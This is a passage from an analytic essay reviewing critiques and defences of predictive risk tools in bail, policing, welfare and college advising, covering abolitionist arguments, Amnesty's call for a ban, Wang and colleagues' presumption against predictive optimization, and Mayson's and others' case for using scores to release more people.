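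Critics made related complaints before machine learning reached the courts. Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon described a new style of punishment in 1992, and later critics have called risk tools a continuation of it. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) summarises the charge that these tools move "risky" offenders around instead of rehabilitating them. Schwerzmann begins with tools from the 1960s, but Stevenson and Cox, in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the practice of sorting people by dangerousness to the 1920s. Its advocates then wanted to separate offenders who could be reformed from "born criminals", whom they believed to be genetically inferior and wished to confine indefinitely. Modern tools need not share that purpose, but this history makes it harder to present the practice as a neutral technique that was later misused.

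An obvious objection is that crime also puts poor Black and Brown people at risk. If a court releases a man who then shoots a neighbour, it has exposed the neighbour to danger. Schwerzmann replies that American prisons cause crime and damage the places their inmates come from, citing work by the criminologist Todd Clear on neighbourhoods with high imprisonment rates. That may be true of imprisonment on the present scale but not of every prison sentence. The reply also appeals to consequences, although Schwerzmann says elsewhere that the case for abolition should not depend on weighing them.

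Schwerzmann refuses to weigh consequences for two reasons. First, weighing them requires a goal, such as public safety or racial fairness, and no calculation can establish that the goal is right. A society has to choose it and can always dispute the choice. Second, anyone who argues about outcomes already treats judging as a kind of computing. If a tool turned out to predict slightly better than judges do, the argument would be settled without anyone having discussed whether courts should sentence on predictions at all. The second reason has some force. Few people would agree to convict a man of burglary because an accurate model picked him out, however many burglaries this prevented.

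But a society that has chosen its goals still has to care what happens to people. Suppose a state dropped its risk scores and its judges responded by jailing more defendants, most of them poor and Black. Schwerzmann's account of decisions gives no reason to reconsider dropping the scores. An abolitionist who did reconsider would be judging the policy by its consequences, and would need evidence about what judges do without the scores.

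Schwerzmann has since turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to *alignment*, the effort to make them behave as people intend. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) distinguish four senses of the word: a technical sense from sequence modelling, the ethical evaluation of a trained model's output, the further training that steers the model away from undesired behaviour, and the philosophical debate about AI as a threat to human existence. A model first learns what *is* usual in its data, and engineers then add values about what it *ought* to produce. Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that alignment is fundamentally an ethics of control, and that it weakens people's capacity to make fuller ethical judgements and political decisions about how to live with AI. Tafani argues more bluntly, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, that talk of fairness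 and value alignment draws attention away from simply refusing automated statistical decisions about people. One possible reply is that a society can decide whether to use a model and still want control over the models it uses.

### What abolition means

Schwerzmann follows the philosopher and activist Angela Davis, for whom abolition means building new institutions as well as ending old ones. Davis took up W. E. B. Du Bois's view that the United States ended slavery without creating the institutions that would have let freed people live as equals. In *Abolition Democracy* (2005), she applies this to prisons, arguing that schools, health care and other institutions should take over the problems that prisons now contain, leaving prisons without a function. Schwerzmann also quotes Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, who describe abolition as "the founding of a new society".

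Some of the replacements already exist on a small scale, and *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes two. In *restorative justice*, people concentrate on repairing harm instead of punishing the person who caused it. In *transformative justice*, they also try to change the conditions that led to the harm.

Abolitionists accept some smaller steps. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore separates "reformist reforms", which extend the reach of prisons and police, from changes that leave fewer obstacles to abolition. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) applies the distinction to bail. Supporters of risk assessment tools accept that courts will jail people before trial and want courts to choose them better, while abolitionists want to end pretrial detention. The two proposals can look compatible because both seem to address the unfairness of cash bail.

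### Two critics of reform

Chelsea Barabas's distinctive claim is that bias is the wrong thing to argue about. *Beyond Bias* (Barabas, 2020) criticises mathematical definitions of fairness and managers' preferred standards for accuracy, transparency and validity because both leave out whether a tool reinforces punitive practices, which even an unbiased tool could do effectively.

Barabas came to this view through a failed project, which *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) recounts. In 2016, Barabas and other researchers planned a platform on which court administrators could audit risk tools for accuracy and bias. They invited a group of community organisers to help design it, but the organisers declined. The organisers thought the problem was a punitive courtroom culture, and that the same court records could be used to study judges. Their refusal led to the model of judges who break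 the law when setting bail.

In 2017, Barabas and colleagues proposed using machine learning to identify factors associated with reoffending, so that researchers could design and test ways to help. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) objects that this is hardly different from prediction and still takes for granted the labels that police, juries and parole officers attach to people.

The available data can also determine a study's answer in advance. Barabas describes a well-known study of electronic monitoring that accounted for 122 variables, but not employment, housing or the strictness of the supervising officer, which many former prisoners consider the most important causes of a return to prison. When a state official suggested a similar study, Barabas's team turned it down. Rejecting a poor study was defensible, but abolitionists need good studies if they want to persuade others that monitoring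 does harm.

In *Reaction to* "Beyond Bias", the law student Anderson accepts Barabas's criticism of the tools but calls the abolitionist framework "mere idealism", saying it doesn't explain how anyone would carry it out or how researchers would keep the qualitative evidence it needs reliable. This is a fair criticism of Barabas's essay, but it applies less well to the campaigns against pretrial tools, which make specific demands about hearings and evidence.

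In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin is more interested in why harmful tools win support. Benjamin uses the term *New Jim Code*, after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South, for technologies that reproduce old inequalities while people regard them as more objective or progressive than the practices they replaced. On this account, a well-meant improvement can be dangerous because it makes a system more acceptable and helps it spread. For example, a county may introduce ankle monitors as a humane alternative to jail, then put them on people it would otherwise have released without conditions.

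Barabas gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. LEO Technologies offered prisons software that transcribes inmates' phone calls and searches them for keywords, and promoted it as a way to hear cries for help from people who were ill. The company said a search for "coughing" had found an inmate who spoke of a plan to cough on guards, so software promoted as a form of care gave the prison a new threat to manage.

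Benjamin's account explains how such a product attracts buyers, but it can't show that every tool meant to help people works this way. An ankle monitor that actually replaces a jail cell is an improvement for the person wearing it. Finding out whether monitors have replaced jail requires checking each county.

### Harm from accurate predictions

Unlike the other critics, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues largely from consequences. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he contends that profiling can do harm even when the predictions are right.

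In a hypothetical group of 10,000 drivers, 8% carry illegal drugs, and in a second group of the same size, 6% do. If police stop 500 drivers from each group, they find 40 carriers in the first and 30 in the second. The first group then accounts for 57% of the arrests, which is also its share of all carriers. If police correctly predict that the first group carries drugs more often and make all 1,000 stops there, they find 80 carriers instead of 70. The first group then accounts for every arrest, although 43% of carriers belong to the second.

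Harcourt calls this a *ratchet* because people later treat the arrest and prison figures as evidence of who commits crime, which seems to justify still more attention to the same group. The risk of a self-confirming loop is greater in policing and fraud investigation than in bail, because searches create outcomes while detention hides them. Police could avoid misreading the figures by comparing arrests per stop instead of total arrests, but they would still have placed the whole burden of searches on one group for ten more arrests.

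Profiling might even increase crime. Suppose the extra stops persuade 50 carriers in the first group to give up, while 100 more drivers in the second group start carrying drugs because nobody stops them any longer. The total number of carriers would rise from 1,400 to 1,450. The effect depends on how strongly each group responds to the chance of being caught, which police rarely know. Better predictions therefore may not reduce crime, though this example doesn't prove that they increase it.

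Harcourt also disagrees with the common complaint that statistics treat people as members of a group. Courts and prisons spent much of the twentieth century trying to fit punishment to the individual, and Harcourt regards the risk score as the high point of that effort because it uses as many facts about a person as possible. Harcourt would prefer that police and tax inspectors choose whom to check at random, so that everyone who breaks the law runs the same risk of being caught.

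### The campaign against pretrial tools

Most of the organised opposition in the United States concerns bail. In 2018, 119 organisations signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a joint statement against the tools. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and about twenty funds that pay bail for people who can't afford it. They want courts to end money bail and release most defendants without any risk score. A court could detain someone only after a prompt hearing with a defence lawyer. The prosecution would have to produce clear and convincing evidence that this particular defendant was likely to flee or, where the law allows that ground, posed a danger to a specific person. The defendant would have a right to a fast appeal.

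The signatories are not all abolitionists in Davis's sense, and they also set conditions for places that keep the tools against their wishes. These conditions would turn the tool into a means of releasing people. It must never recommend detention. If it doesn't recommend release, the defendant gets a hearing, and the judge need not see the score. Designers should treat a needless detention as a far worse error than a mistaken release. The tool should give its prediction as a chance of success, and a court should withdraw it if an independent audit finds no fall in the number of people detained.

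Supporters of the tools thought the two sides were closer than the statement implied. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which backs the development of pretrial tools, replied that it too wanted less detention, less racial bias and more openness. It said risk assessments had a valuable role in achieving these goals.

Over the next two years some of the tools' supporters changed their minds. Five groups representing defence lawyers and public defenders had endorsed validated tools in May 2017, but in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), defender groups warned that the tools might do nothing about existing racial bias and asked for outside groups to monitor them. The Pretrial Justice Institute had spent years promoting risk tools as a replacement for money bail. In February 2020 it announced that they could no longer be part of its solution, because they were built on data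 that reflected structural racism and their use deepened the inequality.

The Community Justice Exchange, which supports local bail funds and organisers, wants a wider ban. In its guide for organisers (CJE, 2019), it also opposes score cards and any other formula that a court uses to decide on release. This is more consistent than banning only software, since a judge can add up points by hand. But it is unclear how this position applies to rules that favour defendants. A law requiring release for everyone charged with a minor offence is also a formula, though it depends on the charge and makes no forecast about the person. Robinson and Koepke (2021) note that courts have powerful ways to change pretrial practice with or without risk tools.

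### Police scores and Amnesty's call for a ban

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, has campaigned against predictive policing, in which police use past records to choose places and people to watch. Its 2018 report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* called for the city to dismantle its predictive policing programmes. One of them, LASER, added a point to a person's score for each recent contact with police. A high score led to more attention from officers, and so to more contacts and more points. An auditor could have recommended dropping that rule, but the coalition wanted the programmes abolished because it regards them as a continuation of a long history of police surveillance of Black, Brown and poor residents.

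The broadest and newest demand comes from Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), published in June, which calls on all states to ban *risk profiling* in law enforcement, social security and migration. Amnesty uses the term for any assessment of how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. The ban would cover simple hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even if a human made the final decision. The accompanying news release, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026), adds that authorities must stop the development, production and sale of such systems. Its examples include Denmark's checks for benefit fraud, France's system for residence permits and Australia's automated debt recovery scheme. The Australian scheme calculated past debts from averaged income and did not forecast anything, so Amnesty's demand extends beyond predictive tools.

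Unlike Schwerzmann, Amnesty relies on human rights law, under which a state may treat groups differently only if it has a reasonable and objective justification. The researchers drew on earlier investigations in nine countries and on 133 scholarly publications, and sought out work more favourable to prediction. They argue that risk profiling always treats marginalised groups differently, because the data reflect past injustice. They also argue that states can't justify this treatment, because the profiles are inaccurate and nobody has shown that they reduce crime or fraud.

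The second step depends on evidence about particular tools, and here Amnesty International sometimes claims too much. It says states should assume that a correlation is spurious unless someone has rigorously ruled this out. But a fact can help predict an outcome without causing it, as seeing umbrellas helps predict rain. The rule makes more sense as a standard of justice, under which a state should not hold a fact against someone unless it can explain how the fact relates to wrongdoing.

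Amnesty is more persuasive about human review. When an official overrules a bad score at the end of a fraud investigation, the state has already put the family through the investigation and treated them as suspects from the moment it selected them. In the Dutch childcare scandal, an investigation could cost parents their income long before anyone heard their appeal.

Amnesty would allow profiling in other fields with safeguards, including transparency, redress and participation by the people affected. Its definition of profiling does not cover a hospital's estimate of who needs extra care. It also distinguishes profiles from concrete signs of wrongdoing by a particular person, so a welfare office under such a ban could still investigate a claimant whose documents contradicted each other. Without such a sign, the office could check claims at random, as Harcourt recommends. Random checks would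 probably find less fraud per check than an accurate profile would, and they would still trouble many honest families, but no group would face a larger share of the checks than its share of the claims.

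## The case for a presumption against predictive tools

Amnesty would ban risk profiling in three fields, however well a particular tool performed. A less absolute position is to presume that tools that predict people's futures are unacceptable, but allow developers to rebut that presumption with evidence. They would have to do so before a court or an employer could use the tool. At present, critics usually have to show that a tool does harm before anyone changes or withdraws it.

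*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) made the main case for this reversal. Solon Barocas, one of its four authors, had helped organise the first FAT workshop. The 2023 draft called the tools "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues wrote instead that the approach's problems cause it to "fail on its own terms", but they still placed the burden of evidence on developers.

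### Which tools the presumption covers

*Predictive optimization* is their name for using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future outcomes. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. Other ways of automating admissions don't qualify. Admitting everyone above a certain test score applies a hand-written rule, without machine learning. A model trained to imitate admissions officers copies past judgements and doesn't forecast outcomes. Ranking high schools by how well their graduates are likely to do involves prediction, but the decisions are about schools.

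The definition includes COMPAS, even though a judge makes the final decision, but leaves out software that sends police to particular streets. Wang and colleagues don't claim that everything outside the definition is acceptable.

*Against Predictive Optimization* singles out predictive optimization because of how the decision rule is chosen. When an agency automates its eligibility rules, officials have already written those rules and can defend them. In predictive optimization, the developer chooses a target and keeps whatever rule predicts it best. Officials can then present a debatable policy as a fact about the world.

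### From 387 sources to eight cases

Wang and colleagues looked for real examples in 387 sources. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from the NeurIPS conference in 2021, and competitions and data sets on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. They found 47 possible cases and chose eight tools that seriously affected people's lives, were widely used and still in service, and were documented well enough to assess.

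The researchers drew seven objections from more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of AI in decisions about people, according to the project's summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. They looked for evidence of each objection in each case, which made 56 combinations. The last column of the table counts the flaws that earlier research had shown in each tool, according to the 2023 draft.

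| Tool | What it predicts | Decision | Flaws with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or missing court | Release or bail | 6 of 7 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeat reports | Whether to investigate a family | 6 of 7 |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whom to interview or hire | 3 of 7 |
| Navigate | Dropping out of college | Which students to help | 2 of 7 |
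| Facebook's suicide tool | Suicide risk | Whom to refer for a welfare check | 2 of 7 |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health-care costs | Whom to give extra care | 2 of 7 |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | 1 of 7 |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to sell life insurance | 0 of 7 |

That makes 22 direct findings, 12 of them about COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. For the other 34 combinations, Wang and colleagues relied on research about similar tools or on their own analysis. They attribute the gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, and deny that the evidence is weak. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more information from Velogica's maker, but it doesn't establish that Velogica has all seven flaws. The objections were also drawn from past controversies, several of which COMPAS had caused, so it is unsurprising that they fit COMPAS.

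The way developers build these tools is a better reason to expect the same flaws elsewhere. Every developer has to choose a target, train a model on past data and connect the prediction to a decision, and each flaw arises at one of these steps.

### The seven flaws

A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Facebook's software looks for users at risk of suicide, and the company may ask the police to check on them. Even if the software is right, the visit can be dangerous, because people with untreated mental illness are 16 times more likely to be killed in encounters with the police.

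Developers also rarely have a record of the thing they care about, a problem called *target-construct mismatch*. An airline that wants good flight attendants may have to settle for predicting who will stay for a year.

*Distribution shift* occurs when the people a tool scores differ from the people in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

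Prediction also has limits. No amount of data about a person will reliably reveal a crime they will commit on the spur of the moment.

Statistical adjustments cannot remove the causes of disparate performance between groups. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Navigate was 2.8 times as likely to label Black women high risk as white women. The university could change the labels without changing the conditions that produced the gap.

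People need a way to contest mistakes, but explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that vendors promise. In Allegheny County, a glitch gave some families wrong scores, and they couldn't object because they didn't know about it. Wang and colleagues also cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Finally, people change their behaviour in response to a score. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proposed American system for allocating kidneys would have favoured the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. This incentive was one reason the proposal failed.

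Developers can address most of these problems by running trials, collecting local data, using simpler models and paying people to hear appeals. But buyers want a cheap product that works with existing records and needs few staff, and each remedy makes the product slower or more expensive. The seven flaws therefore count most heavily against the promise that a tool will be accurate, fair and efficient all at once, and less against an expensive tool that is carefully built and run.

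### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Suppose a college can offer an adviser to only one of two students who are both likely to drop out, one because of poor grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Wang and colleagues use this hypothetical example to show why a risk score doesn't tell a college whom to help.

| Student | Chance of dropping out without an adviser | With an adviser | Difference |
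|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling with coursework | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Planning to move | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

A tool that ranks students by risk would send the adviser to the student who is moving. Across 100 such pairs, the college would prevent about two dropouts this way, compared with about 30 if it helped the struggling students instead.

In symbols, let Y₀ be 1 if a student would drop out without an adviser, and Y₁ be 1 if the same student would drop out with one. Let x be everything the college knows about the student. The student's risk is

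P(Y₀=1 | x)

and the benefit of an adviser is

P(Y₀=1 | x) − P(Y₁=1 | x)

Nobody can observe both Y₀ and Y₁ for the same student. The college could assign advisers at random and compare the results. It could also compare similar students who did and didn't have an adviser, but then it must assume that it has recorded everything relevant about who got one.

Ordinary records may not even reveal the risk, because they include people who have already received help. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma to intensive care, where they got better treatment, so one hospital tool predicted that these patients had a lower risk of returning to hospital. If a hospital had relied on the tool to decide who could do without intensive care, it might have harmed the patients that care was protecting.

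Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The person only needs a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows what it does in the rain. But a doctor considering a drug needs to know whether this patient would do better with it than without it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued in 2015 that many policy problems are like the umbrella decision, but Wang and colleagues report finding none that are. A mathematical model in Liu, Barocas and colleagues' *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* also gives reason to doubt that a prediction is often enough, because there are usually many possible ways to help each person.

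Kleinberg's main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little good if the patient dies soon afterwards. If doctors had operated on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest 10%, they would have avoided 10,512 futile operations, but they would also have delayed surgery for 38,533 people who were not going to die soon. The risk of death also doesn't show which survivors would benefit most.

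*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) applied the distinction to criminal justice. Many agencies use risk scores to choose treatment, but the statistical methods behind the scores identify facts that correlate with reoffending and may not cause it. For example, heavy policing may produce both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment would then predict rearrest, but a course to improve people's attitudes would not reduce arrests if the policing continued. Barabas and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to test any remedy in trials, as drug companies must. In one survey of evaluations in American criminal justice, only 16% had used randomised experiments.

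An agency that chooses whom to help by risk alone loses more when the people at highest risk are not those who would benefit most. One American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend job services. In a 2003 study, the economist Dan Black and colleagues found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, officials used risk scores to recommend supervision before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented somewhat more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but that its effect was also larger on average for white defendants. They warn that these estimates are not a sufficient basis for policy.

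An agency may still have good reasons to prioritize people by risk. It may believe that the neediest should come first even if others would benefit more, and risk is easier to estimate than benefit. Liu and colleagues accept both reasons but want agencies to state them openly.

### How the presumption and the rubric work

Wang and colleagues base their presumption on the seven flaws and a minimal test of *legitimacy*, the right to exercise power over others. The public has accepted these tools on the promise that they are accurate, fair and efficient. In their view, an institution that breaks this promise has exceeded the power the public gave it. Because the same flaws appeared in all eight cases, they expect new tools to have them too, until a developer shows otherwise.

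Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that this approach confuses how well people use power with whether they are entitled to it. A passer-by who predicted defendants' behaviour better than a magistrate would still have no right to set bail. Likewise, a company that sells an accurate tool could still be making policy without authorisation. Wang and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient, and they too complain that courts have passed power to Northpointe. But a developer could satisfy their test without showing any right to make the decision, so the test needs a separate check on who has the authority to decide.

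They would require more justification from a government than from a private company, more for a tool that imposes a burden than for one that offers an opportunity, and more where people have no alternative. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs to justify very little.

Wang and colleagues' *rubric* turns the flaws into 27 questions, two to five for each flaw. A civil liberties group can put these questions to a county that plans to buy a tool, a journalist can use them to guide an investigation, and developers can check their products against them before selling. Wang and colleagues say that developers shouldn't be allowed to go ahead without satisfactory answers, but they don't specify who should judge the answers. Until a regulator or a buyer takes on that role, a vendor can ignore the questions.

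They also suggest replacements. A college could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, acknowledging that nobody can predict precisely who will do best. An agency could use broad categories, as American states did when Covid-19 vaccines were scarce. Officials put health workers near the front of the queue partly because of their risk and partly to recognize what they had done, which a ranking by predicted risk of death would not have allowed. Officials could also explain the categories to the public, and people could work out roughly when their turn would come.

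### Fairness as a property of the whole system

Two years after the draft, one of its four authors wrote *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) for a collection published in 2026. In the essay, Narayanan argues that the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm. Narayanan had co-written a textbook on fair machine learning and describes the work as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

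The essay credits the movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. But discrimination by the software was the main problem in these cases, and Narayanan thinks such cases are rare. Often the institution itself is failing, or people have no effective way to appeal. Sometimes the dispute is political. Amazon once chose areas for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in those areas. A fairness formula can't determine how much a retailer should compensate for a history of segregation.

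Attention to bias can miss the main problem with hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product identifies good workers. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, one system gave the applicant a much higher score. Narayanan argues that employers use such software to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose among applicants, which makes a bias audit "a bandage for a bandage". Narayanan's judgment of the movement is based on examples like these, not on a systematic count, and Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

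In Narayanan's view, fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including its staff, rules, software and appeals. Calling the software fair by itself is therefore a *category error*, the mistake of giving one kind of thing a property that belongs to another. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although releases within each county rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. An audit of the scores alone would not have found this difference between judges.

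Narayanan therefore wants researchers to study *algorithmic bureaucracies*, organisations in which people and software make decisions together. They would have to examine how an organisation sets its goals, how it turns them into a policy, and how staff apply the policy to individuals. Setting goals is difficult. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials seldom agree on their values in advance and discover them by choosing between actual policies. But someone has to specify a machine-learning model's goal at the start, so the choice may fall to whoever writes the software.

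Researchers could also measure things that officials now leave to intuition, such as how risky someone must be before a court may detain them. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers suggested that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them even briefly. A welfare office may find it useful to compare paying for better predictions with spending the same money on helping more people.

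This programme is in tension with a presumption against a whole category of tools. If fairness depends on the entire system, a system that uses a flawed score could still treat people better than the one it replaced.

### Whether human judgement deserves the same presumption

Judges also predict badly, learn little about what the people they detain would have done if released, and treat some groups worse than others. A defendant can rehearse for a hearing as easily as for a questionnaire. Written rules have similar faults. A minimum driving age, for example, is a crude prediction that ignores everything about a teenager except age. If the seven flaws make a tool illegitimate by default, they seem to make the practices it would replace illegitimate too.

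Wang and colleagues give three replies. Simple formulas that staff can calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning, and an agency can test its written rules too. Human decision-making is messy, but it lets people argue about values while making decisions, whereas software applies one definition of fairness to everyone. And if every alternative, including switching the tool off, would cause other serious harms, the tool may be legitimate.

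Under the last reply, a presumption against tools still requires comparing a tool with what an organisation would do without it. Liu and colleagues call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang. Where housing is scarce, for instance, the alternative to a score may be first come, first served, or a caseworker's discretion. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, calls such discretion "a double-edged sword" because staff can respond to facts that a tool misses but can also make worse decisions.

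A developer should therefore have to show that people do better with the tool than under the best available alternative. Requiring the tool to have none of the seven flaws would be unreasonable, because no way of making decisions would pass. The burden of proof still belongs with the developer, who has the data and made the promises. But a strict ban on unproven tools would prevent developers from gathering that proof, so the presumption would have to allow limited trials, as drug regulators do. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A developer could offer this kind of evidence, although it doesn't separate the value of the predictions from the value of the advice.

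Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't meet this burden. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment on college admissions, found that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This finding eases the worry that an arbitrary choice of model determines people's outcomes, but it doesn't show that the reviewers caught the models' mistakes or that the models suited the task.

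### Whether vendors would comply on paper

Abolitionists, by contrast, worry that the presumption would be too easy to overcome. A vendor could hire consultants to answer all 27 questions and then advertise the result, as hiring companies have done with bias audits. HireVue released an audit in 2020 but required anyone who wanted to download it to agree not to quote or share its contents. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a public audit, and they want substantive answers to every objection. Narayanan raises a similar concern about the EU's AI Act, that companies might meet their duties with "compliance theater". The rubric protects against this only if the people judging the answers are independent of the vendor and have the power to reject the tool.

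Even honest answers would not satisfy Schwerzmann, who objects to sentencing people on predictions at all. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out such objections, along with calls to overhaul the criminal justice system. They reason that officials can dismiss a demand to change the whole system as beyond their power, but can't dismiss the question of whether a tool works as its seller claims in the same way. This makes their case harder to evade, but a developer who met the burden could keep selling scores to sentencing courts.

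## The case for using predictive tools to shrink policing and prison

When a court stops using risk scores, its judges usually keep making predictions themselves. Some legal scholars therefore argue that critics should compare a score with the judge who would replace it, not with an ideal of unbiased decision-making. One of these scholars claims that with better tools, the United States could release most of its prisoners without any increase in crime.

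### What replaces a rejected tool

Any prediction depends on the future resembling the past. If police have arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate forecast of arrests will rate Black people as riskier, whether a judge or a formula makes it. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) compares prediction to a mirror, since both methods reflect the same unequal world. The formula reflects the records precisely, while the judge's reflection is cloudy and based on anecdote.

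Mayson calculated from FBI and census data that in 2017 the Black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except driving under the influence, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high. Such gaps can come from policing or from differences in offending. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about equal rates, but police have arrested Black users much more often, so marijuana arrests are a poor measure of offending. For some other crimes, the rates of offending may differ, and Mayson attributes this to segregation and poverty, not to any innate tendency.

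Dropping the score removes neither cause. A judge who reads a defendant's criminal record sees the same arrests that the formula used. The judge may also give too much weight to the current charge, or have a racial bias without knowing it. Because a judge's bias is harder to measure than a formula's, Mayson concludes that returning to human judgement keeps the inequality and hides it.

This claim is about what usually happens. Mayson concedes that the evidence that algorithms are more accurate is "not watertight", and that a bad formula can do more widespread damage than a bad judge. A county that gives judges a score to use alongside their own predictions may also compound the disparities in both.

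*Racializing Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, raises a deeper objection to the claim that courts need algorithms because judges can't overcome their prejudices. It argues that this claim treats racism as a fact of nature, when people made it and can change it. But the comparison between algorithms and judges requires only that judges won't become fair soon, which is easier to believe than that they never can.

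The comparison is not a reply to the campaigners who want courts to release most defendants without any forecast. Mayson accepts that the justice system could stop predicting crime and says people should be debating whether it should, but thinks the system is very unlikely to do so.

### Counting errors and offering help

Mayson also warns that equalising a tool's error rates may not reduce the burden on Black communities. The table combines rearrest figures from Richard Berk's study of juvenile offenders with hypothetical error rates that are the same for both groups: the tool wrongly flags 10% of those who are not rearrested and misses 80% of those who are.

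| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested for a violent crime | 140 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 860 | 960 |
| Wrongly flagged | 86 | 96 |
| Missed | 112 | 32 |
| All errors | 198 | 128 |

The tool makes more mistakes about Black juveniles even though its error rates are equal. The extra mistakes are all missed crimes, and since most crime occurs within racial groups, most of the victims would probably be Black. Adding needless detentions and missed crimes together is questionable, though, because they harm different people in different ways.

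Mayson still does not defend the tools as courts now use them. She argues that if nobody can measure a risk without racial distortion, the state must not coerce people because of that risk, whether the prediction comes from a formula or a judge. Where the data are good enough, she thinks courts should normally respond to high risk with help. Her main example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Its judges and volunteers help them find housing, work and treatment, and restore suspended driving licences. Over 11 years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. The judges who ran the programme reported these figures, and Mayson had volunteered in it.

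A false positive does much less harm if the person is offered housing than if they are locked up. But institutions that can both help and punish may neglect the help. In "focused deterrence", police are meant to offer social services to the people most likely to be involved in violence, while threatening them with heavier punishment. Mayson notes that in practice the services tend to be neglected.

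### Releasing the lowest-risk people first

*Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, starts from low scores. Its author, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees with abolitionists that prisons and police do grave harm that reform can't remove, but cites evidence that indiscriminate cuts increase crime. One study estimated that every 10 to 17 additional police officers prevent about one homicide a year, with a larger per capita effect for Black victims. Voters seem to share the concern about crime. Support for defunding the police among Democrats fell from 41% in June 2020 to 25% in 2021, after homicides rose.

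*Algorithmic Abolitionism* proposes ranking people by predicted risk, releasing those with the lowest risk first, and continuing up the ranking until another release would raise crime above its present level. It would have courts manage risk with as little prison as possible, whereas Schwerzmann wants them to stop managing risk.

Judges' mistakes leave room to release more people. In this invented example, judges choose almost at random and release 60% of each risk group. The tool releases everyone in the low and middle groups.

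| Group | People | Chance of rearrest | Judges release | Rearrests | Tool releases | Rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 15% | 240 | 36 | 400 | 60 |
| Middle | 400 | 30% | 240 | 72 | 400 | 120 |
| High | 200 | 60% | 120 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | 180 | 800 | 180 |

The number of people detained falls from 400 to 200, with no more rearrests than before. The tool frees 320 people whom the judges would have detained. It also detains 120 people whom the judges would have released, and police would not have rearrested 48 of them. The better judges are at recognising risk, the less a state can gain by replacing their decisions with the tool's.

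The result also depends on holding the number of crimes constant. One passage of *Abolition by Algorithm* instead sets the cut-off at the current reoffending rate, which could increase the number of crimes. Suppose judges release 200 of 1,000 people and a third of them, about 67, reoffend. If a tool released everyone with a risk below one third, and this meant 800 people with an average risk of 20%, 160 would reoffend.

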